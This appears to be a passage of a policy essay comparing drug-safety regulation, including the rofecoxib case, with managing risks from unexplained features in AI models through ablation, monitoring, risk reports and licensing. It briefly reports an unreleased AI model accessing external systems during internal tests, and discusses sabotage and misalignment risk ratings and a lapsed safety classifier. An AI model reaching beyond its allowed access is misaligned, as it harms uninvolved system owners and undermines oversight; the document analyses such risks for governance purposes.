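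ICH based these numbers on past experience, statistics and what is practical. Most side effects first appear within a few months, so it asks for fewer people at longer treatment durations. It asks for more people if animal studies or related drugs suggest a late harm, or if the drug's benefit is small. When ICH wrote the guideline, Japan accepted as few as 500 people because it required companies to watch for side effects after a drug went on sale.

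FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) adds that the 1,500 should include only people who took repeated doses, since some harms do not appear after a single one. In the later BIA 10-2474 trial, serious harm appeared only after repeated doses. FDA also accepts more uncertainty about a drug's risks when the drug treats a deadly disease with no good alternative treatment, and less when its benefits are few.

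By the same reasoning, a developer has little reason to tolerate uncertainty about a feature that does nothing useful, and could ablate unnamed features that seem to contribute nothing. But two features can back each other up in producing refusals, so ablating many at once could remove a safeguard that tests of individual features had not revealed.

### Rofecoxib

Merck sold the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx. The drug blocked the enzyme COX-2 and largely spared COX-1, which helps protect the stomach. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after trials in more than 5,000 people, over three times the number in ICH's guideline.

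In 2000 a trial called VIGOR compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people. Those on rofecoxib had fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 of them had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The first publication left out three of the 20. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, but the trial couldn't settle this because it had no placebo group. ICH had warned in 1995 that comparing a new drug with another active drug does not directly measure how often an event would happen without treatment. In 2002 the FDA added the findings to the label, and the drug stayed on sale.

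The APPROVe trial gave a clearer answer. It tested whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the bowel, and 2,586 people took either the drug or a placebo for up to three years. Forty-six people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by a blood clot, which is 1.50 events per 100 people per year against 0.78. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

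The harm amounted to about one extra event a year for every 140 people, well above the 1 in 1,000 in ICH's guideline. But it was hard to detect because many people with arthritis are old enough to have heart attacks anyway. At APPROVe's rates, ICH's 100 patients treated for a year would have had 1.5 events instead of 0.8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A one-year trial would need about 3,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm.

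Doctors' reports were of limited use for the same reason, since a doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little cause to blame a painkiller. An off-target panel would probably not have helped either, because the leading explanation is that blocking COX-2, the intended target, caused the harm.

Even after Merck withdrew rofecoxib, experts disagreed about whether its benefit justified the risk. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market, but Merck did not bring it back.

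### Withdrawing trust from software

A security company can reverse a verdict much faster than a drug company can recall a drug from pharmacies. Its product sends back telemetry, which is data about the files on customers' machines and what those files do. When analysts learn that a file they had judged clean is malicious, they change the verdict, and the product blocks the file on every connected machine. FireEye announced the SolarWinds backdoor on 13 December 2020, and Microsoft's antivirus product began quarantining the altered files three days later. The quarantine could not recover what the intruders had already taken during the previous nine months.

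Trust in a software publisher can also be withdrawn. A certificate links the publisher to its signing key, and the organisation that issued the certificate can revoke it. Ciubotariu explains that revoking a certificate used to sign a threat also removes trust from any legitimate files signed with it. SolarWinds had to re-sign its genuine products with a new certificate before the old one was revoked in March 2021. Ablating a harmful feature could have a similar side effect, because the network may also use that direction for harmless tasks.

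Fast reversal brings its own risk, and one of the questions in Q9 is whether a safeguard introduces new risks. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows machines. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but the update affected about 8.5 million machines, many of which could not stay running long enough to receive the correction.

### Risk reports for AI models

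The AI developer Anthropic publishes something close to a risk-acceptance document. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, it issues Risk Reports that give its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying its models. It removes some sensitive details and aims to have independent outsiders review the reports.

The company practised first with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

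Anthropic's risk ratings have risen since then. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

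The next full report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic linked its risk assessment to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

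Raising a rating because of uncertainty is in the spirit of Q9. But ICH also wants words such as "low" defined in as much detail as possible. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether moving from "very low" to "low" doubles the risk or multiplies it by a hundred.

Anthropic's reasons for these changes concern incidents and mistakes, not parts of the model that nobody understands. A one-word rating can't show how much of the risk comes from such parts, but a developer could add a list of the unnamed features it examined and state the share of the model's activity that no dictionary explains. The list would resemble the "unidentified A" entry in a medicine's specification, and an outside reviewer could question it.

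An earlier model's risk report sometimes covers a newer model. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, Anthropic wrote no new Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.8 because the model did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos Preview. The critique argues that the "very low" alignment rating relies on behavioural measures that may not measure what they are meant to, though it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Relying on an earlier report is also a problem for unnamed features, because a model that is no more capable overall can still contain features that its predecessor lacked. Similarly, BIA 10-2474 harmed volunteers even though other FAAH inhibitors had a good safety record.

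Anthropic also counts benefits differently from a drug regulator. Its report covering Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, followed by a "risk-benefit determination". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report also has a section on these benefits. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, but the benefit of having Anthropic at the frontier counts in favour of every model the company might release, so it can't help distinguish a good release from a bad one.

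OpenAI has stopped some work on its own initiative. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was tightening its controls after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its behaviour. Outsiders can learn about such decisions once the company announces them, but can't easily tell how close other training runs came to being paused.

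The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign it to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The developer sets criteria for each risk, with tiers based mainly on what the model can do, and adds a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities. The developer chooses this margin by judgement, whereas the pharmacologist's margin is a ratio of two concentrations. The code sets no separate criterion for unexplained parts of a model, though it lets developers use other suitable measures.

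*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer writing one would have to justify the step from "our tests of these features found no harm" to "these features are safe enough to use", which would make the gap between the two claims easier to see. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. If only the developer could look inside the model, a claim about unnamed features would be fragile because no independent party could reproduce the check.

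### Monitoring an unnamed feature

A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep monitoring a feature after release. Calculating one feature's activity on one token takes about one multiplication for each number in the layer's activation vector, or 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. Monitoring a thousand unnamed features would add roughly 0.1% to that model's computation, and monitoring a million would nearly double it. The company could therefore monitor a selected group and raise an alert when any feature exceeds the highest activity seen in the original survey.

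The developer also needs a counterpart to doctors' reports of side effects, and could use conversations that led to a complaint or were flagged by a safety classifier. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a month, and an unnamed feature is active in 30,000 of them. If 10,000 conversations are reported in one of these two ways, the feature should be active in about three of those by chance. Twelve would look alarming, since a feature this rare would reach that count by chance only about 7 times in 100,000. But among a million such features, about 70 would reach twelve by chance, so the developer would have to check any feature that did against a second month of data.

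A developer that hosts its model can also run the kind of experiment that would have revealed rofecoxib's harm much sooner. The developer could ablate the feature in a randomly chosen half of the conversations where it becomes active and compare the results with the other half. If harm occurred at the rates seen in APPROVe's rofecoxib and placebo groups, about 6,800 conversations would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the feature became active in 1,000 conversations a day, the experiment would take about a week.

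The experiment works only if someone can recognise the harm in the conversation, but a planted bug may do its damage months later in another company's software. The experiment would also expose some users to a feature the developer already suspected, which raises the question of whether to tell them. And monitoring can fail unnoticed, as Anthropic's eleven-month gap shows.

If monitoring finds a problem, the developer of a hosted model can cap the feature, return to an older model or switch the service off. A developer that has released a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, has none of these options, because anyone can copy the file and run it on a disconnected machine. The developer receives no telemetry from those copies and can't recall them. By contrast, tablets that Merck had already sold could be returned to the pharmacy, and patients who kept theirs eventually ran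 out.

A decision to release weights is close to final, so it should face a stricter criterion than a decision to host the same model. A developer could compromise by hosting the model first and releasing the weights after a period of monitoring without serious problems, though later users could still retrain the model and change what its features do. Open release also has a safety benefit, since outside researchers can look for harmful features themselves. An outsider found the XZ Utils backdoor, although by then the software was already installed on his machine.

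### Who bears the harm?

A patient who takes a drug usually receives both its benefit and most of its risk, and can read the leaflet before deciding. With AI, the benefit and the risk can fall on different people. A customer may save hours of work with an agent that damages a stranger's computer, and the developer earns revenue whether or not the damage occurs. The owners of the external systems that OpenAI's unreleased model accessed got no benefit from the test and had no chance to refuse.

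Telling users about residual risk, as ISO 14971 requires, does not protect bystanders. ISO notes that people judge a risk differently when exposure is involuntary or the cause is poorly understood. Both would apply to a bystander harmed through an unnamed feature. A developer weighing risk against benefit should therefore separately count the harms to people who gain nothing, since a large benefit to customers can otherwise hide those harms.

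### Should a government agency decide?

One way to represent those people is to give the final decision to a public body. Seth and Sankarapu recount that a California bill, SB-1047, would have required third-party safety determinations and a way to shut a model down, backed by civil penalties. The governor vetoed it, and a later law, SB-53, relied on disclosure and incident reporting instead. In September 2026, Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such requirements would not necessarily include a government licence for each model.

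In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined the stronger option of approval regulation, in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and obtain a licence that depends on the results. They found that it fits AI badly in several respects. The product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread beyond the user, and many actors share responsibility for building and using a model.

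The first two problems are worse for unnamed features. Retraining, new tools or even a new prompt can change when a feature is active and what it leads to, whereas a tablet's composition is fixed. The FDA can ask for 1,500 patients because it knows roughly what risks a sample of that size can rule out. No agency could yet choose a number of prompts with the same confidence, because nobody knows how often auditors miss naturally occurring harms in features.

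Supporters of approval can answer that the missing knowledge is a reason to require experiments. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA is a valuable example partly because it makes companies produce information. Drug companies run large trials because they can't sell a drug without them. If developers couldn't sell a model until they reported how often their audits found planted features, they would probably measure that rate.

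Critics also point to the harm done by delay. People who would have benefited from a delayed drug do not appear in any side-effect database, so a regulator may be blamed less for waiting too long than for approving too early. Large AI companies could also afford an approval process more easily than small ones. Approval before sale would come too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. Drug regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring permission before the first human trial, but the BIA 10-2474 trial had permission and still harmed volunteers.

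Rofecoxib met the usual standard for approval and still harmed people for five years, so approval alone is not enough. Conditional approval seems a better fit for a hosted model. An agency could license the model for a limited time, require the developer to monitor selected unnamed features and share the results, and name in advance the findings that would suspend the licence. The agency would accept less testing before release in exchange for surveillance afterwards, as Japan did when it accepted 500 patients. The same terms would not work for released weights, because suspending the licence would not remove the copies.
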